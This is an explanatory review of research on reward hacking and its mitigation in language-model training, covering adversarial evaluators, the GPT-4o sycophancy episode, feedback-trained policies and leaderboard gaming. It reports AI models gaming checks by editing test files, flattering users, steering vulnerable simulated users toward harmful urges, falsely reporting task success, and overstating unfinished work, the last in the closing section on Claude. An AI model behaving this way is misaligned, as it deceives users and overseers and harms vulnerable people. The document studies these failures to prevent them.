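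Research on programming tasks also suggests that the training setup matters. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argues that reward hacking is a problem of training dynamics as well as of badly specified rewards. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 coding runs and found that policies that hacked more at the start did not always reach a 50% hacking rate sooner. This doesn't contradict the exposure result, because that result compares patterns within one run, while *SimHack* compares different policies and training settings. Changing the problem order, the learning rate or the number of answers per problem also changed the timing, even with the same starting policy. Putting easy problems first made hacking happen earlier, perhaps because this left the hard ones for late in training, when correct answers were too rare to compete with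 hacks.

Deng and colleagues built a simulator from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. It predicted the typical onset of hacking in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight held-out settings, with an average error of 11.3 per cent. They then used it to choose problem orderings that delayed hacking by 96.6 per cent on average. But the simulator needs every answer to be labelled as correct, a hack or neither, and no automatic checker can do this on a hard-to-grade task.

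### How far this carries to hard-to-grade tasks

Lyu and colleagues studied one small policy and seeded it with behaviour it hardly ever showed by itself. Their unseeded controls showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Longer runs may produce exploitation without seeding, since neither Zhao and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report seeding the policies that learned to fool their judges. Exploits can also enter training data by accident. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers collected example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept those that passed the tests, but about 1.2 per cent of the solutions they kept contained a hack. That is close to the share of a single pattern in the two-pattern runs.

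The larger difference is that on a hard-to-grade task, the exploitable feature may be part of an otherwise useful answer, as when a rubric judge credits a criterion that the answer only partly meets. A lone bracket, by contrast, is wrong on every problem, and a simple rule can find it. Ordinary policies probably write partly correct answers of this kind often, so propensity would be high from the start and seeding would be unnecessary. The reward is also usually a graded score, so exposure would have to count undeserved points instead of wrongly accepted answers.

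The runs in which Wang, Hao and colleagues planted biases in a rubric judge come closer to this case, because they involved instruction following and medical advice, and the policy was not seeded. The researchers used an odds ratio to measure how strongly each rewarded feature was associated with good answers in the first 60 steps. If one in five good answers and one in three poor ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and 0.5, and the ratio is 0.5. Features with ratios near 1 took hold between steps 68 and 116, while self-praise, with ratios of 0.53 and 0.57, took until steps 478 and 460. Training for real quality may therefore spread a flaw that happens to accompany good answers, and exposure at the start does not capture this effect. The pattern is tentative because it rests on only six exploited runs.

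An audit before training would need to measure three things for each suspected flaw. The first is propensity, which developers can estimate by sampling the starting policy on the prompts that training will use. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers, about 5 per cent of what one of their runs generates. A pattern that never appeared among them almost certainly had an exposure below 0.19, too low to matter in 300 steps but perhaps not in several thousand. The research group EleutherAI has tried to estimate how often rarer exploits occur by steering a model towards them and correcting for the steering, but early in training its estimates were too low by orders of magnitude.

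The second measurement is the undeserved reward, which is the hardest to obtain without a checker. Developers can repeat Fan and Yoon's deletion test, or insert a false claim into an answer, and see how much credit the judge still gives. Artificial faults may differ from the policy's own, so experts should also grade a sample of real answers. Estimating the false positive rate for one flaw to within 5 percentage points can take about 385 poor answers, or nearly 5,400 for 14 flaws. The third measurement is the spread of rewards among answers to the same prompt, which determines how strongly training reinforces an undeserved point. Because of the later takeovers, developers would have to repeat all three measurements as the policy changes, and they would still miss any flaw that nobody thought to list.

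## Adversarial training of evaluators and the comparison with GANs

Developers can train an evaluator alongside the policy, using the policy's current answers, instead of auditing the evaluator before training. The best-known design of this kind is the *generative adversarial network* (GAN), introduced in 2014 and widely used to generate images. Preference-based training resembles a GAN in some ways, but further training improves an evaluator only if the new labels are correct. The experiments below differ mainly in where those labels come from.

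### How a GAN works

A GAN has two networks. The *generator* G turns random numbers z into a sample, such as a photograph of an animal. The *discriminator* D receives a sample, either real or generated, and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates between the two networks, using a single objective that *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) gives in its standard form:

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

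Here x is a real sample. Training the discriminator raises this quantity by moving its outputs towards 1 for real samples and towards 0 for generated ones. Training the generator lowers it by making samples that the discriminator rates as more likely to be real.

Let p(x) be the share of real samples that are of kind x, and q(x) the share of generated ones. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

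D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Suppose that 30 per cent of the real photographs show dogs and the rest show cats, while the generator produces dogs only 10 per cent of the time. The best discriminator gives dogs a probability of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 of being real, and cats 0.7/1.6, or about 0.44. The generator can therefore do better by producing more dogs. Once dogs make up 30 per cent of its output, the game is at equilibrium, because every sample gets 0.5 and no change in the mix will help.

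With the best discriminator, the objective equals twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) minus log 4. Its lowest value is −log 4, or about −1.39, which the generator reaches only when its samples have the same distribution as the real ones. This result assumes an ideal discriminator and a generator that can produce any distribution, and real training may never reach the equilibrium.

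### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The policy corresponds to the generator in a GAN, and the reward model to the discriminator. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, built such a system with ordinary reinforcement-learning software by putting a discriminator where the reward model normally goes. An image generator can learn directly from the discriminator's gradients. A language model samples discrete tokens, which block those gradients, so the discriminator's output has to serve as a reward.

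| | GAN | Standard RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| When the evaluator trains | Alongside the generator | Before the policy |
| What it trains on | Real samples and the generator's latest ones | Pairs of answers, often from the starting model |
| What its labels record | Where each sample came from | Which answer a rater preferred |
| Ideal result | The same distribution as the real samples | The highest reward after the KL penalty |

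In the gold-model experiments, each proxy was trained on the starting policy's answers and then stayed fixed, so nothing corrected its mistakes about answers that became common later. A discriminator's mistakes should not last as long, because if the generator exploits one, examples of the exploit soon appear in the discriminator's training data, labelled as generated.

Chi and colleagues trained a discriminator to tell the answers of GPT-5-Chat from those of a smaller student model, and used its output as the student's reward. When they froze the discriminator before training the student, the student began reward hacking after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When they kept training the discriminator alongside the student, they saw no reward hacking.

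The difference in labels matters more on hard-to-grade tasks. Suppose 10 per cent of a policy's answers cite an invented source, and 1 per cent of experts' answers do. If raters can't tell that the source is invented, they will choose such answers about half the time, and a reward model fitted to their choices won't penalise them, however many new comparisons the raters make. An ideal discriminator, trained on equal numbers of answers from the policy and the experts, would give an answer with an invented source a probability of 0.01/0.11, or 0.09, of being an expert's, and an answer without one 0.52. Nobody would have to notice the invented sources, because the answers are labelled only by who wrote them.

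A real discriminator would still have to recognise invented sources, which is hard without looking them up. It would also penalise harmless differences from the experts' answers, such as shorter paragraphs. And because it rewards resemblance to those answers, it would mark down an answer that was better than any expert's.

GANs are also known for *mode collapse*, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of sample. This is largely a separate problem from overoptimisation, since an overoptimised policy can give a wide variety of bad answers. A generator that keeps producing one flawless photograph of a cat has collapsed, even though each copy is a good sample. Similarly, a policy may answer every request for a poem with the same fine sonnet even if the reward model judges poems perfectly, because an ordinary reward gives no credit for variety.

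The word "adversarial" has another meaning in research on robustness. An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to change a fixed model's output. For example, changing a few pixels in a photograph of a cat can make a classifier label it as a dog. *Adversarial training* in this sense adds such inputs to the training data with the correct label, which researchers know because the alteration is too small to affect it. A bad answer from a policy may not resemble any good answer, so its label has to come from another source.

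Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tried two attacks on a reward model. One replaces words with synonyms, and the other rewrites an answer in a style such as biblical prose. By their strict standard, an attack succeeded if the reward model scored the result above average while a gold reward model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Neither attack succeeded on any test prompt.

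### Fresh labels for fresh answers

The simplest way to keep an evaluator up to date is to collect new comparisons on the latest policy's answers and fit a new reward model to them. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement-learning runs gives a rough idea of the benefit. It puts the gold score at d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose a developer splits the same distance into k equal rounds and retrains the reward model before each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final score is

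k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k. With α at 1 and β at 0.4, a single run peaks at 1.8, when d is about 4.5. Two rounds covering the same total distance would reach 3.0. The gain can't keep growing with k, because the formula breaks down at very short distances.

This calculation also assumes that the gold model labels every round. Raters who make consistent mistakes will repeat them in every round, and the effects can build up as each new reward model accurately learns their mistaken preferences. In the earlier sycophancy example, one round with a KL penalty weight of 1 raised the share of answers endorsing a false belief from 20 to 27 per cent. If each further round measures the penalty from the latest policy, the share rises to 36 per cent after the second round and 46 per cent after the third.

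New labels are also expensive. At Lambert's figure of a dollar or more per comparison, labelling 20,000 pairs costs at least $20,000 a round. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* tries to avoid this cost by reusing one set of human comparisons. GPT-4 and the current policy each answer the same 20,000 prompts. The reward model then trains on the old human comparisons and these new pairs, with GPT-4's answer always labelled as better. No person compares the new answers, so the method relies on GPT-4 being better than the 7-billion-parameter policies in the study.

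The new pairs raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out human comparisons from 63.0 to 67.1 per cent after one round. Further training on the old comparisons alone raised it to only 63.5 per cent. A version trained without the human comparisons scored 56.6 per cent, so learning to prefer GPT-4's answers could not replace training on human comparisons.

The policies improved as well. With DPO, GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting model's on 74.2 per cent of prompts, compared with 68.9 per cent when the reward model had trained only on human comparisons. People who compared answers to 100 prompts also favoured the policies trained with the new pairs. But the DPO test lasted one round, so the reward model never trained on the updated policy's answers. The improvement may simply come from GPT-4's answers. Only a simpler method, which samples four answers and fine-tunes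 the policy on the best, ran for three rounds. Its lead over training with a fixed reward model grew each round, as measured by other reward models.

### Searching for bad answers that score well

Bukharin and colleagues train a separate policy to attack the reward model, rather than waiting for the policy being optimised to find a flaw. In their method, Adv-RM, the attacking policy's reward is r₁ − λr₂ as long as r₁ is above the starting policy's average for the prompt, where r₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and r₂ is the score from a second reward model. They tried values of λ from 8 to 12.

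Suppose λ is 10 and the average score is 0. An answer that scores 2.0 on the first model and 1.5 on the second gets a reward of 2 − 15 = −13, while one that scores 0.5 and −2.0 gets 0.5 + 20 = 20.5. The attacking policy therefore learns to write answers that score very badly on the second model but still above average on the first. Bukharin and colleagues keep the answers on which the two models disagree unusually strongly. They pair each with an above-average answer from the starting policy and label the latter as better, without human review. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this process, the attack no longer worked.

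They also attacked three reward models that were among the best at the time. Four people judged 50 pairs for each method without knowing how the method worked. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which these judges rejected the reward model's choice.

| Reward model | Synonym attack | Ordinary policy, trained too long | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 19.6 | 20.0 | 100 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 13.2 | 23.6 | 83.0 |
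| Nemotron 340B | 17.9 | 17.7 | 78.9 |

Each reward model had its own weakness. Skywork gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to answers without punctuation. Llama 405B was a poor substitute for human judges on the attacks against Llama-Nemotron, confirming only 24 per cent of them, while people had confirmed 83 per cent.

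Only models evaluated the policies trained with the retrained reward model. When a gold reward model scored them, the peak score during training was slightly higher and the later decline was much smaller. In the tests with human preference data and language-model judges, the policy stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as in ordinary RLHF. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test set, hardly changed (from 83.3 to 84.0 per cent), so test accuracy alone would not have shown most of the benefit.

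The labels are reliable only for extreme cases. Among the attacking policy's answers, disagreement between the two reward models had a correlation of −0.70 with the gold score, so more disagreement usually meant a worse answer. Among ordinary answers the correlation was −0.05. As Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge, the method also shares the weakness of any ensemble, in that it can't find an answer that both reward models overrate. Both models learned from raters' choices, so they are likely to overrate a wrong answer that persuades raters.

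Ordinary training may never produce the answers that Adv-RM finds. An ordinary policy trained for three times the best number of steps met the strict standard on only 1.3 per cent of test prompts, and its answers were often good apart from quirks such as too much formatting. By the exposure measure described earlier, gibberish that a policy almost never writes poses little danger at the start of training. Still, the retrained reward models held up for longer, so fixing extreme flaws seems to have helped with other flaws too.

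In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) keep the reward model fixed and train a second evaluator to check it. A policy called the Hacker learns to write answers that score highly. A small network called the Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability that the high score is deserved. The Hacker loses reward when this estimate is low, so it has to find exploits that the Auditor misses.

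The Auditor's good examples are answers that raters preferred and that also passed a task-specific check. For bad examples, Beigi and colleagues choose Hacker answers that score above the preferred answer but differ from the rejected answer in an unusual direction. They compare two directions inside the reward model, from the rejected answer to the Hacker's answer and from the rejected answer to the preferred one. A high score with a poor match suggests an exploit.

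They then train a new policy on the reward r·A^γ, where r is the reward model's score, A is the Auditor's score, and γ sets how severely a low A cuts the reward. In a test on high-scoring answers, the reward model's scores barely separated good answers, which averaged 0.91, from exploits, which averaged 0.89. The Auditor's averages were 0.89 for good answers and 0.21 for exploits. With γ at 2, an answer with the average scores of a good answer keeps a reward of 0.72, and one with the average scores of an exploit keeps 0.04. The formula suits only positive rewards, because multiplying a negative reward by a small A would raise it towards zero.

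The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The "retrained" column is for the policy trained against a reward model that had learned from the Hacker's answers, with no Auditor. Code gaming means writing expected outputs into a program or altering its tests.

| Measure | Before training | PPO | Adv-RM | Retrained | With Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (%) | 34.1 | 67.6 | 47.6 | 43.1 | 36.4 |
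| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Summary length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
| Code gaming (%) | 3.8 | 56.9 | 36.4 | 32.3 | 18.4 |
| Programs correct at first attempt (%) | 31.6 | 37.1 | 37.3 | 36.8 | 38.4 |

The Auditor kept nearly all the gain in helpfulness and prevented most of the rise in sycophancy. These measurements came from benchmarks, program tests and GPT models, and no people graded the answers.

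Beigi and colleagues say the Auditor works better than retraining because a retrained reward model is a one-time fix, while the Auditor acts throughout training. But they freeze the Auditor before training the final policy, so both evaluators are fixed at that stage. A more likely explanation is that the reward model's activations contain information that is lost in its single score. A policy trained for long enough might learn to exploit the frozen Auditor's mistakes too.

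An Auditor may also miss kinds of exploit it was not trained on. Beigi and colleagues measured how often it rated a good answer above an exploit, where guessing gives 0.5. When they trained it on sycophancy and tested it on length bias, or the reverse, it scored 0.75 to 0.77. When they trained it on either of these and tested it on code gaming, or the reverse, it scored only 0.55 to 0.62. They also say the method may not catch failures caused by faults in the preference data. It could therefore miss a convincing mistake that raters approved, unless the task-specific check exposed it, and a hard-to-grade task may have no such check.

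### Learning from examples of good answers

Chi and colleagues' system uses no preference labels. They collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to about 200,000 prompts and trained the discriminator to score each one above the student's answer. The table shows the average scores GPT-4o gave to answers on 500 test prompts. GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7.

| Student | Before training | Fine-tuned on the teacher's answers | Adversarial training |
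|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

People compared answers from three of the students. In almost all comparisons, they preferred the adversarially trained version more than half the time and the alternative less than 30 per cent of the time.

Length may explain part of this. The 7-billion-parameter student averaged 414 tokens after adversarial training, compared with 320 after fine-tuning and 329 for the teacher. The student's and teacher's lengths would match at a GAN's equilibrium, so the student had not reached it, and this obvious difference remained even though the discriminator kept learning. Chi and colleagues also used GPT-4o's scores to choose which checkpoint to report, which favours whatever traits GPT-4o rates highly.

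A discriminator can also supplement another reward. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained a policy to play chords along with a live melody without seeing upcoming notes. The main reward measured how well the chords fitted the melody, and policies trained on it alone learned to repeat a few safe chords. Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that compares the policy's chord sequences with those in collections of songs, so a sequence that repeats two chords throughout gets a low reward for realism.

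Twelve experienced musicians played with three systems and rated them. The system with the discriminator had the highest average on every question, and it beat an earlier reinforcement-learning system by a statistically significant margin on speed of adaptation and sense of control. One musician complained that the earlier system "just keeps giving me the same two chords". But that system had also trained on fewer songs, and its objective had no term to encourage variety, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of the discriminator. Wu and colleagues isolated that effect in simulation by removing only the discriminator, which left the harmony strong but made the chords less varied, according to automatic measures.

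In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) train a language model by multiplying two rewards, so that the model gets no reward unless its answer passes a check, and the reward for a passing answer is a discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote it. They first applied this to fixing faulty programs, with 22,000 human fixes as examples. Accuracy on the programs' tests rose from 50 to 65 per cent. Training on the tests alone produced a model that was about as accurate, but it rewrote whole programs where people had changed a few lines.

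When Damani and colleagues trained the policy on the discriminator's reward alone, it learned to make small edits but did not fix more programs. They conclude that the style of an edit is easier to learn from examples than its correctness. This suggests a problem for hard-to-grade tasks, where no tests exist and the discriminator would have to recognise correctness by itself. A policy trained that way could learn to imitate an expert's style while still giving wrong answers.

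They also tested story writing, which has no objective check, so they used a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to compare each story with one by a person. A different judge, GPT-5.5, evaluated the results and chose the policy's stories over people's 2 per cent of the time before this training and 22 per cent afterwards. A policy trained on the first judge's verdicts alone won slightly more often, but over half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10 per cent of people's. About 30 per cent were overwritten, a fault almost absent from the other policies' stories. The discriminator kept the stories closer to what people write, though no readers checked whether they were better.

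The discriminator in this experiment received only short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone, written by a language model. When Damani and colleagues gave it the full text, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung up and down during training. Short descriptions prevent this but also limit what the discriminator can detect. For example, if the descriptions leave out factual errors, the discriminator cannot penalise them.

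### Adding an outside checker

A program that checks answers can correctly label a mistake that would fool every rater. In a *prover–verifier game*, a verifier learns to judge solutions while a prover learns to write solutions that the verifier accepts. Bukharin and colleagues point out that the version by Kirchner and colleagues (2024) works only on tasks with a rule-based checker, such as the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. A verifier trained this way would help on hard-to-grade tasks only if it could also catch convincing mistakes in those tasks.

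Related methods train a *critic*, a model that evaluates reasoning, against the policy. Damani and colleagues describe one by Liu and colleagues (2026) that rewards both correct final answers and sound steps, as judged by a critic that learns alongside the policy. Another, by Cai and Provilkov (2025), replaces the checker with expert demonstrations, so it could apply to tasks that no program can check. But it would depend on how well a critic can learn correctness from examples.

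Checkers can have flaws too. Damani and colleagues tested this on Countdown-Code, where the policy has to reach a target number using arithmetic. The policy submits both a solution and the file that tests it, so it can earn the reward by changing the test file instead of solving the problem. The examples of good behaviour came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10 per cent of them contained this hack.

With the flawed check alone, almost all of the policy's submissions were soon hacks. Hacking stayed above 96 per cent at every strength of KL penalty tested. Hacked submissions reuse much of the wording of honest ones, so the penalty on them can be small. With the discriminator, hacking rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1 per cent. True accuracy, measured with the original test files, rose from 20 to 60 per cent.

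The theory of GANs doesn't fully explain this success. If 10 per cent of the examples contain a hack and only 1 per cent of the policy's answers do, an ideal discriminator whose only input was whether an answer was hacked would give hacked answers a score of 0.10/0.11, or 0.91, and honest answers 0.48. It would therefore favour hacked answers until they were as common in the policy's output as in the examples. The real discriminator must have behaved differently, possibly because the policy's hacks looked different from o4-mini's. Damani and colleagues don't claim that the method will always prevent reward hacking, and their explanation assumes that the examples show the desired behaviour.

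### Keeping the two models in balance

Training two models against each other is less stable than training a policy against a fixed reward. If the discriminator becomes too good, it gives all of the policy's answers nearly the same low score, and the policy can't learn which ones are better. If the discriminator learns too slowly, the policy exploits it as it would a frozen reward model.

Wu and colleagues control this with a schedule. For the first 200 steps, they update the discriminator once every five policy updates. After that, they update it only when the policy's average realism reward over three updates is above 1. The reward is −log(1 − D), so a reward of 1 corresponds to a D of about 0.63. Beigi and colleagues use a similar schedule and also keep 1,000 of the Hacker's past answers, so that the Auditor can still detect old exploits. Without the initial phase, code gaming in the final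 policy was 25.5 per cent instead of 18.4 per cent.

Other systems were just as sensitive. When Chi and colleagues skipped the discriminator's initial training, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. Giving the 3-billion-parameter student a larger discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8. In *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, continuing to train the previous round's reward model worked for two rounds but failed in the third, so the main version starts each round with a fresh reward model. Damani and colleagues say their engineering effort reduced instability but did not eliminate it.

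The extra training also takes more compute. Adv-RM used 672 hours of A100 processor time, three times as much as ordinary RLHF in the same study. Chi and colleagues' largest run took about 30 hours on 16 H100 processors, and Beigi and colleagues report about 72 hours on eight A40s. The policies in these studies had at most 14 billion parameters.

On hard-to-grade tasks, choosing the settings may be a bigger obstacle than the amount of computation required. Beigi and colleagues found that γ worked best at 2 for sycophancy and length and at 3 for code gaming, and that higher values began to suppress good answers. Like the stopping point and KL penalty in the gold-model experiments, γ is hard to tune without a separate measure of quality.

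## Evidence from deployed assistants

Companies can also train chatbots on users' ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, whose training included such ratings. The model began to flatter users and agree with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

### The GPT-4o update

The update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one change was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The existing rewards covered correctness, helpfulness and safety. The updated model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

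Before release, automated evaluations generally looked good, though none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The small share of users given the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experts who try out each new model worried about its tone and style, and some said it felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because the users in the test had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call".

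OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up ratings, choices between two answers, and how people use the model. OpenAI had used the new reward to train the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so those ratings could rise whether the model had become more helpful or only more agreeable. The test was supposed to check the reward, but like the reward, it could not reliably show which had happened.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

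In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It was more cautious about the cause in a longer account published three days later. OpenAI knew first-hand what it had added to the reward, what its tests had found and why it had released the model. But it only believed that the changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports a training run that left out one change to isolate its effect.

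Several changes can produce sycophancy together even if none would do so alone. In an invented example, the main reward gives a flattering answer 0.50 points less than a frank one. Adding user ratings reduces this gap by 0.22 points, and two other changes reduce it by 0.15 each. The frank answer still scores higher with any two of the three changes, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.02 points, and training makes it more likely. This is consistent with OpenAI's remark that each change had looked beneficial by itself. No single change is the cause in this example, since removing any one would have prevented the problem.

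Afterwards OpenAI committed to blocking releases over faults such as deception, hallucination or an unsuitable personality, even when the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a fault was testers' judgement. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when users eventually discover that advice was bad, but on many hard-to-grade questions they never find out.

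### How users' ratings differ from paid comparisons

A paid rater usually compares answers to the same prompt, while a user typically gives a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. User ratings cost the developer nothing and come from people who know what they were trying to do, which a paid rater often has to guess.

User feedback also has weaknesses, which Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Users may want their own views confirmed. They often rate an answer before its consequences appear, and they may not see everything the model did. A few may deliberately reward harmful answers.

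The most important difference between paid raters and users is how much information the policy can have about them. It normally has none about a paid rater, so training can reinforce only the tricks that work on raters in general. A user's messages and stored profile may show that the user is easily swayed, and the policy can then learn to treat that user differently. The same can happen with paid raters if they hold the conversations themselves, as they did for some of Anthropic's preference data.

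### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams and colleagues tested this danger with language models playing the users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that already had safety training, using Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which learns from single answers marked as good or bad. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, who rated its answers. The researchers then used the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

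Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in four kinds of conversation. When users described a harmful urge, such as returning to drugs, and rated encouragement highly, the policy encouraged drug use. When it tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and users could not see the failure, it falsely reported success. It left out the drawbacks when users asked whether to try something risky, and it endorsed extreme views when they raised a political topic. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

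At first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy conversations so that only 2 per cent of users did. The policy still learned to encourage harmful urges in those users, while giving the rest appropriate advice. It identified the 2 per cent from their profiles, which contained hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result did not depend on the exact wording of those hints.

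Selecting the best-rated conversations can give a small group of users a large influence. If a developer keeps the top sixteenth (6.25 per cent) of conversations as good examples, and the 2 per cent of users who are vulnerable give the highest ratings, their conversations make up 32 per cent of those examples. Yet an auditor who read 100 random conversations would find about two with vulnerable users on average, and would have a 13 per cent chance of finding none. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, whose prompts lack the cues in users' profiles, gave the policy that targeted vulnerable users the same scores as the original model.

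Two attempts to prevent the harm had limited success. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even as 75 per cent of the training examples, barely reduced harmful advice in the therapy conversations, though it improved the policy's scores on the standard tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the policy stopped lying about success and learned to talk users out of booking, a tactic the filter was less likely to catch.

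The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues wrote the prompts that made them reward harmful advice. The researchers call the conversations about risky choices unrealistic, because users who took the risk had a good experience and then rated the policy highly. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if some users give such ratings, but not how many real people would. Unlike the targeted policy, the GPT-4o update was sycophantic widely enough for OpenAI to notice within days.

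### Optimising for a public leaderboard

Developers also compete for votes from the public on Chatbot Arena, the website that supplied comparisons for one of the reward models in Wen and colleagues' study. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and ranks language models by the resulting scores. A model that leads another by 100 points beats it about 64 per cent of the time.

In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Arena, which puzzled users who thought it worse than models ranked below it. The press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* gives a possible reason. The version on Arena, "optimized for conversationality", differed slightly from the one available to users. This difference does not show how Meta trained the Arena version or whether its answers were less accurate.

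Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Arena let some companies test variants privately and publish only the best result, which is best-of-n applied to whole models, with the public as the evaluator.

The researchers measured the advantage by submitting two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is a 95 per cent interval, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average by luck. Votes after release would gradually correct this error, but not the advantage of choosing the variant that Arena's voters like best when the variants really differ. Two different versions of a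 larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data and compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The test prompts came from ArenaHard, a set of difficult questions from Arena users, and GPT-4o chose the winners.

| Arena data in the training mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
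|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

"The Leaderboard Illusion" presents a model's gain on Arena-like prompts, without a similar gain on MMLU, as a sign of overfitting to Arena. But a model could become much better at answering open questions without improving on MMLU's multiple-choice ones. The experiment shows that the gain is specific to Arena-like prompts or to GPT-4o's preferences. People would have to check whether the answers had improved. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena.

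In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, Arena welcomed the feedback and said it planned improvements, but disputed some figures. It objected to the claim that open-source models made up 8.8 per cent of the leaderboard, and put the share of open models at 40.9 per cent. Much of this difference comes from how "open" is defined. Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9 per cent of Arena's data to fully open-source models and another 29.7 per cent to models with public weights, or 38.6 per cent in total. Arena also rejected the claim that private testing can add more than 100 points. The study's own figures for this gain are inconsistent, at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

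A different problem is that voters may reward presentation. Arena has published rankings that adjust for style by adding terms for length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose one model wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with another, a lead of 0.41 in log-odds, and its longer answers account for 0.30 of that 0.41. The adjusted lead is 0.11, equivalent to winning about 53 per cent. Like the regressions in the audits of preference data, the adjustment misses features that nobody has measured and can penalise useful length.

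### Overselling unfinished work

Users now give assistants whole projects and often rely on the assistant's own report of what it did. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that these reports are often misleading. He draws mainly on his work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down problems, mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program could not easily check.

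A user asked a model for a dataset of questions that require several steps of reasoning. In the first version, the questions gave away an intermediate answer. When the user asked to see some examples, the model displayed them neatly and did not mention the fault. When he asked whether there were any issues, it identified the fault at once. The same user also asked for a small research project that reproduced a published finding and extended it. The model skipped substantial parts and did not say so in its report.

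A second copy of the model, acting as reviewer, caught many of these problems, but a persuasive report could mislead it too. Projects that cheated and overstated their results sometimes looked better to reviewers despite achieving less. Greenblatt estimates that prompts and reviews tailored to his work fixed about 80 per cent of one problem and 50 per cent of a related one.

Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is reinforcement learning on tasks where the grader can't easily tell finished work from work that only looks finished, though he had no access to Anthropic's graders and presents this as a guess. A length penalty would strengthen the effect. Suppose a grader gives 1 point to work that looks complete and 0 to work that it recognises as incomplete, and the penalty deducts 0.10 points for doing the whole task and 0.04 for doing part of it. The partial version then scores higher on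 average if the grader catches it less than 6 per cent of the time.

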